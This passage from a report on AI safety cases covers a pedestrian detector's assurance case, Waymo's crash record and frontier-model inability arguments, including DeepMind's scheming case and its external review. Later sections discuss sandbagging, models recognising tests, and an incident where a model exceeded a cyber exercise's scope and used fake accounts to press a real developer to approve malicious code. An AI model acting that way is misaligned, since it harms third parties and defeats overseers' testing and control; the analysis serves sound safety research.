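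Borg and colleagues acknowledge many other gaps. Hardly anything in the simulated scenes varied except the clouds. The cage was so unreliable at close range that they switched it off within 10 metres. They tested for ghost braking using only geometric shapes, although the hazard they had identified includes animals. They also gave every shape the same simple radar signature, and realistic signatures might have changed the results. Because the industrial partners feared liability, the project largely removed the record of which partner had contributed what, and Borg and colleagues accept that this threatens the validity of their work.

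"Ergo, SMIRK is Safe" argues that its safety case shows how to provide sufficient evidence that the component is safe in its operating conditions. The results for the construction worker and for runs of images are good reasons to disagree, even if SMIRK is only used in simulation. The two-year project shows that a team can build a full safety case for a learned component. It also shows why publishing one is useful, since readers need the detailed results to find such problems.

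Borg and colleagues released the code, the argument and 185 gigabytes of data so that others could widen the operating conditions, move SMIRK to other simulators or study how to update a safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites their work as an automotive example in a literature that mostly deals with narrow technical or legal problems.

### Tracing failures to their causes

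*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) describes how such a failure develops. Limits in the data or design leave a model with a weakness, and certain inputs expose it and produce a wrong output. If later checks miss that output, the system acts unsafely. In SMIRK, the narrow choice of training figures left the cage unable to recognise some people. The construction worker's approach exposed this weakness, and only the driver could then correct the error.

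Burton treats rejecting unfamiliar inputs as a way to catch a model's errors. SMIRK's cage also created errors by discarding correct detections, so a safety case needs evidence about both effects.

His four categories of evidence apply to different points in this chain:

- Direct measurement of how often the whole system fails.
- Tests and analysis of particular weaknesses in the model. For example, SMIRK with its cage missed 22% of pedestrians who were partly outside the image.
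- Evidence that measures active during operation, such as the cage, stop errors from causing harm.
- Evidence that measures taken during design, such as adding construction workers to the training images, remove the causes of weaknesses.

Burton expects direct measurement alone to be insufficient in most cases. Knowing why failures happen helps engineers predict ones that their tests didn't cover. For example, if they establish that the cage rejects people in unfamiliar clothes, they can expect it to reject a beekeeper even if they never tested one.

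He writes the safety requirement as a contract. Let A stand for the assumptions about an input i, such as clear daylight, and G for what the component guarantees, such as detecting the pedestrian:

for every input i, if A(i) is true, then G(i) is true

Nobody can prove this for a realistic system, so engineers set a minimum probability that the guarantee holds when the assumptions do. That probability depends on how common each kind of input is in real use, which they never know exactly. In practice, they measure a failure rate in which every test input counts equally:

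measured failure rate = (inputs that satisfy A but violate G) / (inputs that satisfy A)

SMIRK's results show that this simplification can matter. The detector misses about 3% of pedestrians within 50 metres when the three pedestrian figures are equally common. Near roadworks, where perhaps four in five pedestrians are construction workers, it would miss just over 7%, and the safety claim would be false.

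In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) identify gaps that engineers must close before AI-based autonomous systems reach the integrity of conventional safety-critical ones. They trace these gaps to the causes of uncertainty in the safety argument. Among other remedies, they recommend building causal models of the system and its environment, so that engineers can judge more rigorously whether the safety requirements are complete and consistent. For SMIRK, such a model might start from the reasons people are on country roads, such as roadworks and breakdowns. Breakdowns matter because SMIRK does not cover a driver sitting on the road beside his car.

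A causal model can still leave out a cause that nobody thought of. Burton and colleagues accept that some uncertainty will always remain because the system and its environment are complex, and they want developers to keep revisiting the argument and to be open about how strong its claims are.

### Arguments about the whole system

AMLAS covers only the learned component. Habli and colleagues propose a larger structure around it, the BIG argument, which is meant to be balanced, integrated and grounded. "Balanced" means weighing safety against other values, such as privacy and fairness. "Integrated" means connecting technical evidence to social and ethical questions. "Grounded" means keeping to established safety practice, for example by matching effort to risk.

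The structure has four parts. An ethics argument explains the trade-offs and why the people affected should accept them. A system argument covers hazards and safeguards such as backup equipment and human oversight. AMLAS provides the third part, for models with a specific purpose, such as SMIRK's detector. The fourth covers general-purpose models and relies on evaluations, outside audits and deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour.

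One published example is a system that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. A clinical hazard is that it might recommend a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. Engineers can penalise the model for such recommendations during training. The clinical claim about the hazard and the technical claim about the penalty then depend on each other, so the safety case should connect them. The penalty discourages these recommendations, but the safety case would still need evidence of how often they occur.

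Integration would also have helped with SMIRK. Borg and colleagues treated fairness as a question of gender and age and balanced their data accordingly. The figure that the cage performed worst on differed from the others in occupation, and his work also gives him a reason to be on the road. An ethics argument that asked who bears the risk might have led them to check his results separately. Habli and colleagues offer a sketch with illustrations, not a finished case, so it shows where each argument belongs but not how strong each must be.

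### Arguing without a right answer

Borg and colleagues could score every image because the pedestrian's position in the simulation was known. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers systems whose outputs cannot be checked against known correct answers. Its case study is an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government. Experts can reasonably disagree about which bid is best, so developers cannot simply count the system's errors.

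Lee and colleagues provide templates for building a case from different types of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim may, for example, be about what a model can do. The argument for it can rest on a demonstration, a comparison, a causal explanation, an estimate of risk or an accepted norm. They list seven families of evidence, including experiments, expert judgement, formal proofs and records from use. The types may overlap in a real case. They also offer patterns for four recurring problems:

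- Developers discover what a model can do only after training it.
- No reliable answer key exists.
- The system keeps changing.
- Someone has to decide whether a risk is below an acceptable threshold.

When there are no known correct answers to test against, the safety argument concerns marginal risk, meaning how much the new system raises or lowers the existing risk. Developers choose a baseline, such as the people who do the work now, and argue that the AI system is no worse. They can also measure the system against a stand-in for the correct answers, such as expert consensus.

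Hawkins and colleagues give a medical example of a comparison with people, although reference diagnoses were available in that case. A system that sorted eye patients by urgency labelled urgent cases as routine 13 times, and one of the eight specialists in the comparison did so 20 times. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the system outperformed that specialist on this type of error, but the numbers are too small to be sure. If both were equally prone to the error and their mistakes were independent, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 30% of the time.

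With tenders, even the number of errors is unknown. Suppose two human panels judge the same 100 competitions and choose different winners in 15 of them, while the AI system differs from the first panel in 14. This supports the claim that replacing the second panel with the AI system would change few outcomes, but it doesn't show that the outcomes are right. If both panels favour well-known companies, a system that copies this preference will agree with them more often than a fair system would.

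Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline has often never been formally certified, and that comparison makes the argument less deductive. Such a case therefore needs a sideclaim that the baseline is itself acceptable, and it should have another covering harms that the baseline cannot cause. An unaided driver may overlook a pedestrian but is not exposed to ghost braking, so comparing only missed pedestrians would make SMIRK look better than it is. The comparison should also account for scale, because a biased system could affect every department that uses it, while a biased panel affects the tenders it judges.

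These cases therefore set very different standards for what is enough. SMIRK had to stay within fixed error rates that nobody had derived from a tolerable level of harm. A comparison with a baseline needs no such rates, but it leaves open whether the baseline is safe enough. It is most convincing when people already accept the baseline's risk for good reasons and can measure both systems in the same way.

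A comparison can also go out of date. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications depend on large language models from outside suppliers, who may change them without notice. They want developers to link the claims in a safety case to live measurements and to keep each approved version in a registry. Without such measurements, a government department could keep citing a comparison with its human panels after the supplier had replaced the model that was tested.

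## Field records and confidence that changes in operation

In real use, a system receives the inputs that matter, including ones its developers never thought to test. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, publishes an unusually full record of how its cars perform in service. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo calculates that they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same places.

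### How Waymo compares its cars with people

The crash counts come from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Waymo includes every collision involving its cars in which anyone reported an injury, whoever was at fault. The human benchmark comes from police reports of crashes involving passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads in the same counties. Waymo raises the human injury rate because people do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. It also gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, since crashes are more common in dense areas.

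| Area | Miles driven (millions) | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

These rates imply about 182 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020. With that many crashes, chance could shift the 82% by only about three percentage points, so errors in the benchmark matter more. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the overall reduction would still be about 74%, and only a very large error in the benchmark could reverse the result. The last column varies mostly because the human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while Waymo's rate is similar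 everywhere.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, tested the claim by a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written accounts of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars between 2021 and 2024. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of the crashes to the police, setting aside the cost of the car's sensors. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these reportable crashes over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

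The agreement on injuries is reassuring, but the city results differ. In San Francisco, IIHS found only 35% fewer crashes. It counted crashes without injuries and compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, whereas Waymo weights its benchmark towards the districts its cars use. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate. The study is not fully independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage and the companies wrote the crash accounts. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for them.

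Critics also question whether the two kinds of driving are comparable. Analysts point out that Waymo's cars use only city roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of the cars' miles in California are without a passenger. That leaves fewer people on board to injure. Waymo has a good reply, which is that airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82%. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Waymo says that nobody has the mileage data to separate them out. The record therefore shows that its cars do better than current traffic, but doesn't show whether they do better than a sober, attentive driver.

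### Why the mileage does not settle deaths

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show a lower death rate than the American average. That average was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/p rule for tests without a failure, showing a lower rate with 95% confidence takes 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have needed twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Waymo's fleet has now driven almost exactly that far, with more than a third of the miles coming in the first half of 2026.

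The US death rate has changed since RAND's estimate. NHTSA put it at 1.35 per 100 million miles for 2022, according to the website Live in the Future, and the number of deaths fell the next year. At a rate of 1.35, the requirement falls to 222 million miles. If the rate has since dropped to 1.2, the requirement is 250 million. Waymo has driven more than both distances, but they apply only to a record without a fatal crash.

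Waymo's cars have been in at least two fatal crashes. In January 2025, according to the website Humanoid Liability, a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles per hour hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo at a red light, and a man died. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, was thrown into the path of another car, and died in hospital. Other people's driving contributed to both deaths, but a fair comparison should still include them because the national rate includes such deaths too.

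With two fatal crashes, the 3 in the rule becomes 6.3, and the required distance at a rate of 1.35 per 100 million miles rises to about 470 million miles. Over the distance Waymo has driven, the national rate would produce 3.7 deaths on average, and two or fewer about 29% of the time. Waymo's record is therefore better than the national average but still compatible with average driving.

Even this depends on what is counted. The national figure counts deaths, whereas Waymo's record counts its vehicles in crashes, so a comparable human rate would count every vehicle in a fatal crash. Waymo reports an average of 1.8 vehicles per crash in police records. If the same were true of fatal crashes, the human rate would be about 2.4 vehicles per 100 million miles, and a fleet with that rate would have two or fewer fatal crashes over the same mileage only 4% of the time. But fatal crashes may involve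 fewer vehicles on average, and the national rate includes country roads and freeways. There are too few deaths to support a conclusion that holds under every reasonable benchmark. Waymo considers its mileage too small to compare deaths and does not report them separately.

Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, three where people would have had 58. This is strong evidence about serious injuries and deaths combined, but deaths alone may not have fallen by 95%. If Waymo obtained police reports for both fatal crashes above, they account for two of the three. In another study, Waymo simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Because people had caused all of these crashes, the simulation could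 not reveal new ways for a driverless car to kill someone.

### What an average leaves out

On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, finding "an imminent hazard to public safety". Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and a separate incident on Highway 280 had involved highway patrol vehicles, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a video of a Waymo trying to pass a police traffic break. After the ban, Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. By 30 November it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same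 Day* (2026).

The freeway incidents don't affect the 82%, because the comparison excludes freeways and Waymo told Fortune that the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Even if freeways were included, such a hazard would barely change an average over all driving. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car meets a closure once in 10,000 miles and wrongly enters one in 100, and that one entry in 20 injures a worker. That would add 0.05 injury crashes per million miles to Waymo's 0.67 and lower the 82% to 81%. Yet each car approaching a closure would have a one-in-100 chance of driving into the road crew's workplace.

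The three cars presumably ran into the same trouble because they had similar software. A fault in a fleet can appear in every car that meets the same conditions, whereas a human driver who misreads a row of cones does not make other drivers misread it. A low average rate of independent mistakes is therefore little protection against many cars failing at once. In April 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped all over Wuhan, including on freeways, and Understanding AI reports that several crashes seemed to follow.

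Reading about individual crashes reveals more than counting them. The newsletter Understanding AI went through 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. When Waymo's cars made mistakes, they had usually stopped in the wrong place or for too long. One ran over the foot of a teenager who had climbed out while it was moving, then stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes. Stopping after a collision is normally sensible. In 2023, a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian by moving off again after a collision. In the teenager's case, however, staying still prolonged the harm.

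Another Waymo car, which was not approved for freeways, took a wrong turn onto one in October 2025 and stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet to the road below. Because nothing touched the Waymo, this crash does not count in the comparison with human drivers. Waymo has a fair reason for this rule, since police records leave out human drivers whose vehicles made no contact. But the rule also excludes one of the main ways an overcautious car can hurt people.

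### New software, new cities and new roads

Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions, so most of the 271 million may be weak evidence about the version now on the road. For injuries, a new version could soon establish its own record, because Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a week. Human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so if the new version drove about two million miles with no more than two such crashes, that would show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower.

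It takes far longer to notice that a new version is worse than the old one. If an update raised the injury rate by half, from 0.67 to 1.0 per million miles, engineers would need more than 40 million miles of driving to have a good chance of detecting the change. At its early 2026 pace, the fleet would take about two and a half months to drive that far, and the new version would look much safer than human drivers throughout.

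The evidence on new cities is encouraging. The 8.6 million miles driven in Atlanta imply seven injury crashes, compared with about 56 for human drivers over the same distance. In Austin, IIHS found early results slightly worse than human driving, but the later result is an 84% reduction in injury crashes over 21 million miles. However, both cities have warm climates, and Waymo notes that its current cities get no appreciable snow. The Atlanta record therefore supports a claim about another warm city with wide roads better than it supports one about Chicago in January.

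The freeway incidents show that a record on city streets provides little evidence about driving on a different type of road. They also show that a fix needs its own evidence. California had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May 2026, and the company had taken corrective steps, but its cars entered construction zones again. The new restriction lasts until Waymo demonstrates that its correction works.

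### Waymo's safety case

Waymo decides whether a new version is safe enough by assessing it against acceptance criteria before release, rather than by relying on its crash record, which serves as a check after deployment. According to *Waymo Safety Methodology*, an online summary of the company's publications, Waymo set out its approach to safety cases in a 2023 white paper that introduced a "Case Credibility Assessment". In Waymo's current account, the top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk. Engineers break down the possible hazards and set the acceptance criteria for three layers: the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the company's operations. The safety case explains this process and includes the results, and an independent analysis considers whether the process is appropriate.

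This division of work is sensible because crash data arrive too late to inform a release. It also means the claim of adequate safety rests on the acceptance criteria and test results. Waymo has published its approach but not the full case, so outsiders cannot tell whether the case for freeway driving included a claim about construction closures, or what evidence supported it. If there was such a claim, three cars in one closure were a defeater for it, and no number of safe miles elsewhere would remove that defeater.

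### Safety performance indicators

Engineers can look for such defeaters before anyone gets hurt. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, introduced the safety performance indicator. This is a measurement with a threshold that engineers attach to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt. For a claim that cars stay out of closed roads, an indicator might count entries per thousand closures encountered. Lagging indicators count outcomes such as crashes, while leading indicators count earlier signs of trouble, such as objects that the car's software classifies with low confidence.

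An indicator can also be poorly chosen. Crashes per million miles would have given no warning about the closures, because the cars got through them without hitting anyone. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) mention Ratiu and colleagues' proposal for a second set of monitors that check the indicators. They also credit Denney, Pai and Habli with the 2015 idea of a dynamic safety case, in which developers keep updating the argument with data from operation.

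In a conventional safety argument, a violated indicator refutes a claim, but months without a violation do not increase confidence in it. Herd and Heinemann want good results to raise confidence slowly and bad ones to lower it at once. They use subjective logic to express confidence as belief, disbelief and uncertainty.

Their example is a network that detects traffic cones in simulated construction zones. In testing it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of only 0.001. They add uncertainty because the test images may not represent the road. In operation, a monitor examines ten camera frames at a time and records a violation for each frame in which the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. The update has two steps:

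1. Add the frames with and without violations to the evidence behind the claim.
2. Move some of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to the evidence of violations in those ten frames.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the engineers discount the test results to the equivalent of eight observations. The next ten frames have no violations, and the ten after that have three. Disbelief for the last ten frames is 3 / (7 + 3 + 2), or 0.25, so the simplest version of the second step moves a quarter of the belief.

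| Stage | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.760 | 0.040 | 0.200 |
| After ten frames without a violation | 0.880 | 0.020 | 0.100 |
| After adding ten frames with three violations | 0.820 | 0.113 | 0.067 |
| After the penalty | 0.615 | 0.318 | 0.067 |

Ordinary counting would have given a belief of 0.820, but the penalty lowers it to 0.615. Because the penalty removes a share of the belief, it would be almost as severe after a million good frames. This is useful in an alarm, but it also means that the result is not a probability that the claim is true and should not be used as one in a risk calculation.

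However, belief recovers too easily. In this example, seven more sets of ten frames without a violation restore it to its level before the violations. At ten frames a second, that takes seven seconds, during which the frames may all have shown the same few cones. Herd and Heinemann assume that each set of frames is independent of the last and plan to relax this assumption in later work.

The choice of indicator is a bigger problem. The procedure counts a frame with no cones in range as a success, so an hour on a road without cones would raise confidence in cone detection. The threshold is also much looser than the original claim, which was based on a miss rate of about 4%. A network that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never cause a violation, and confidence in the claim would keep rising. Counting whole construction zones instead of frames, ignoring roads without cones and setting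 the threshold close to the claimed miss rate would remove most of these faults, but evidence would accumulate much more slowly.

The monitor also requires the true number of cones, which the simulator supplies but a real car would have to estimate. The car might compare its first view of a zone with what it detects from closer up, or with a map of planned roadworks. But the closer view can miss the same cones, and the map can omit a closure that nobody registered.

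Engineers also have to decide how to treat old evidence. Herd and Heinemann suggest increasing uncertainty when fresh data stop arriving, and the same idea could apply when a developer changes the software. Halving the weight of the earlier observations would change the opinion in the second row of the table to a belief of 0.80, a disbelief of 0.02 and an uncertainty of 0.18. The right discount depends on what changed. Engineers might be justified in keeping most of the earlier evidence about cones after switching to a new map, but hardly any after retraining the network.

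## Tests of frontier models and outside review of their safety cases

Waymo can count its crashes, and every month of driving makes the count more informative. Developers of frontier models have no such record for the harms they fear most, which are catastrophes that have not happened yet, so they have to argue from tests. In the simplest case, called an inability argument, they argue that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm in question. If they are right, it does not matter what a user asks for or what the model is inclined to do.

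### From a feared harm to a failed task

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues wrote a template for such a case in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). It concerns the misuse of a model for cyberattacks and takes the developer through four steps:

1. Split the harm into risk models, which are accounts of who might do what damage with the model's help.
2. Choose proxy tasks for each risk model. These are exercises that stand in for part of a real attack and that engineers can run safely.
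3. Fix the test conditions, such as which tools the model has and whether it works alone or helps a person.
4. Run the tests and connect the results to the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

The argument assumes that a model able to make a serious difference to a real attack could also complete the proxy task. The model fails the task, so the argument concludes that it could not make that difference. The logic is valid, but the assumption holds only if the proxy task is a necessary part of the attack and no harder than the real thing. If the task is too hard, a dangerous model could fail it and be wrongly judged safe.

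A model that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since a real attack takes more than one step, but its developer can no longer use the inability argument for that risk model and has to argue from safeguards, monitoring or limits on who may use the model. Anthropic seems to have reached this point in cyber security. It puts cyber safeguards on its generally released models, such as Claude Fable 5, and would hardly need them if those models lacked the capability.

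The template also depends on the list of risk models being complete. Feakins and colleagues object that the template supports one claim, that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with evidence but no argument. Barrett and colleagues' fragment about detecting new attacks, in which each part needed about 99.3% confidence, suggests how much argument that claim would need.

### What a failed task is worth

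A model can fail a task it is able to do because the testers gave it poor instructions, too few attempts or the wrong tools. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation, and users who work with a model for months after release may do it better than testers who had only a few weeks. A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

Invented figures show how much this limits the evidence. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that a model has a dangerous capability and that it lacks it. A model without the capability always fails the tests. A model with it fails them with probability 0.20 because of poor elicitation and 0.05 because of sandbagging. After the model has failed, her confidence that it lacks the capability is:

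0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 80%

Doubling the number of tasks would barely change this, because the same poor instructions or sandbagging would affect the new tasks too. Better elicitation helps more. If it cuts the 0.20 to 0.02, her confidence rises to about 93%. Most of the remaining doubt then comes from sandbagging, which better instructions and tools may not remove.

A model has to recognise that it is being tested to underperform only in tests. Anthropic checks for this recognition in audits where an investigator examines the model's internal workings and a second model scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored that high, compared with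 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, all earlier models.

Cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, recognising tests changed the model's behaviour. Without that, nobody can correct the test results. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 43% of tests at random, the tests will show a rate of 5.7%, and an assessor could calculate the 10% from that. But the situations most likely to make a model misbehave may also look the most artificial. If the model recognised every test in which it would otherwise misbehave, the tests would show no misbehaviour.

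Recognising a test could also make a model less careful, if it concludes that its actions will have no real effects. An incident in 2026 raised both possibilities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave Claude Mythos 5 an exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model exceeded the exercise's scope in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

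AISI later replayed that scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this did not lower the rate of attacks, so a belief that everything was simulated probably does not explain the behaviour. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or test recognition accounts for the improvement. This matters for a safety case because better training should carry over to real use, whereas good behaviour that depends on recognising a test will disappear outside it.

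Inability arguments were supposed to avoid this problem, because a developer who can show that a model is incapable does not need to know how it would choose to behave. But a model might sandbag, meaning deliberately underperform on tests, so the developer still needs a sideclaim about its behaviour, namely that it was trying.

### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

The difficulty is sharpest when the capability under test is the ability to deceive. Google DeepMind published such a case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025). It concerns scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developers did not intend, and it applies to a model in use inside the company. The argument has two branches:

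- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled people and at least basic situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to get around oversight, and situational awareness is knowledge of its own circumstances that it can act on.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks one or the other, because it did poorly on tests of both.

Six outside reviewers examined the case in 2026, each spending about one day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They published their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). They worked from published documents, though DeepMind clarified the meaning of the top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. They used Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield helped to invent.

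The reviewers found much to praise. The top claim is clear and does not require proof that the model's aims are the right ones, which would be harder to establish. DeepMind set out the structure of the argument, named some possible defeaters itself and released its tests for others to use. Few developers had published anything as explicit, and the reviewers could criticise the safety case in detail only because it was so explicit.

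Their criticism began with what the case left out.

| What a reviewer needs to know | What DeepMind's case provides |
|---|---|
| Which decision the case supports | It is unclear whether DeepMind used the case to approve the model or meant it as research. |
| What counts as severe harm | No definition |
| What the system is | "AI model X", with no statement of whether this includes tools, long-term memory or guardrails |
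| Where people will use it | "Internal deployment", which could mean DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees |
| How critical the claim is | No analysis |
| When the case expires | It covers immediate successors within four months, but no measurable event ends it sooner. |

In a separate paper, DeepMind had described severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They then assessed criticality using three factors familiar to car engineers: how severe the harm is, how often people are exposed to it, and whether anyone can control it. Severity was high by definition. Exposure could be high if staff used the model on products such as Search or Android, and control was uncertain because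 a scheming model might evade oversight. The reviewers concluded that the case needed far more rigour than it had.

The missing expiry conditions are a serious fault in an inability argument. The reviewers point out that situational awareness, planning and an understanding of what other people believe all make a model more useful. DeepMind's engineers were therefore working to add the capabilities whose absence the case relied on.

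### The premise about human employees

DeepMind's first branch depends on the premise that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. If they cannot, a model under similar oversight would have to be stealthier than nearly all of them to cause such harm. DeepMind labelled the support for this premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph stating that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company.

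They offered two counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million when faulty software it had installed sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes. In both cases, a single change passed through a privileged channel and the usual checks failed to stop it, without anyone at the firm having to hide anything.

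The Knight Capital loss was below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion, so it does not refute the premise, though it shows how quickly damage can spread. The CrowdStrike outage was well over the threshold. DeepMind could answer that an outage of this kind does not significantly harm humanity, or that its premise was about deliberate sabotage and both events were accidents. The first reply depends on a definition of significant harm, which DeepMind did not give. The second is weaker than it looks, because a misaligned model could submit a harmful change that resembles an honest mistake. Getting one such change past review would take less skill than deceiving its overseers for months.

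The reviewers also described routes to severe harm that involve no scheming. An unreliable model could cause an outage by accident. Staff who rely too heavily on a model could let their own checks decay, leaving a later model with less to evade. The argument about scheming does not address these routes, but the top claim covers them because it states without qualification that the model could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned. The reviewers understood from DeepMind that the broad wording was intentional, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm anyway. If so, the case depends at least as much on oversight as on the model's inability, yet it hardly describes the oversight. Some of the reviewers had noticed on first reading that the text shifts between arguing from inability and arguing from oversight.

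### How far DeepMind's tests support the claim

The reviewers followed Assurance 2.0 and weighed the test results for each branch. They judged that the results moderately support the narrow claim that the model does not reliably show the tested behaviour on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly support the claim that matters, which is that the model lacks the capability in real use. They gave no numbers because the tests overlapped and any figures would have been highly subjective.

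They also objected that DeepMind offered no proof that the model was not sandbagging, and this may be their most important objection. A model that could recognise tests and had a reason to hide its abilities would fail the tests of situational awareness, as would a model that lacked those abilities. If capabilities grow gradually from one version to the next, as they usually do, an intermediate model should pass some of the tests before any model can fail them on purpose. This gives DeepMind a partial defence, but it requires frequent testing and a record of earlier versions, and it would not cover a sudden jump in capabilities.

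The "one or the other" in the second branch may add little protection, because sandbagging or poor elicitation would affect both sets of tests. If an assessor were 80% confident that the model lacked stealth and 80% confident that it lacked awareness, only 4% doubt would remain if the two doubts were independent, but with a shared cause the remaining doubt could be close to 20%. The reviewers list the either-or form among several breaches of CAE conventions, but it is valid logic, and their complaint about the unsupported premises matters much more.

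They also wrote three countercases against parts of the argument. In the first, they argued that test results alone cannot establish that a dangerous capability is absent. In the second, they objected to the comparison with human employees, because a model can work faster than any person can check and many copies can make the same mistake at once. In the third, they argued that no established industry accepts a product based on product tests alone, without evidence about how the developer built it and runs its organisation.

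The review is stronger evidence for its conclusions than for its method. The reviewers credit the structured approach with revealing important concerns, but they report that many of these were evident when each of them first read the case, especially to those with experience of safety work. The formal weighing of evidence was useful as an exercise, but the reviewers could not use its results directly. Experts who spent four person-months on the case might have reached most of the same findings with another method.

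Based on what they lacked, the reviewers recommend that developers state the decision a case supports, define the harm and the system, supply their hazard analysis and say how confident they are. Developers should disclose that confidential evidence exists, explain its role and show it to trusted reviewers. Reviewers should work out their own routes to harm before reading the developer's, so that the developer's list does not limit their thinking. The reviewers say that with closer contact they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material before spending more time on it.

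The main text of the review includes no response from DeepMind to these findings. DeepMind's safety framework partly answers them, since it describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The case served its purpose as research, because it gave others something precise to criticise. But DeepMind also cited it in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the public description of the model, and readers could reasonably have taken it as grounds for the release. The review appeared in April 2026, almost a year after the case and long after the case's four months had run out.

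### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

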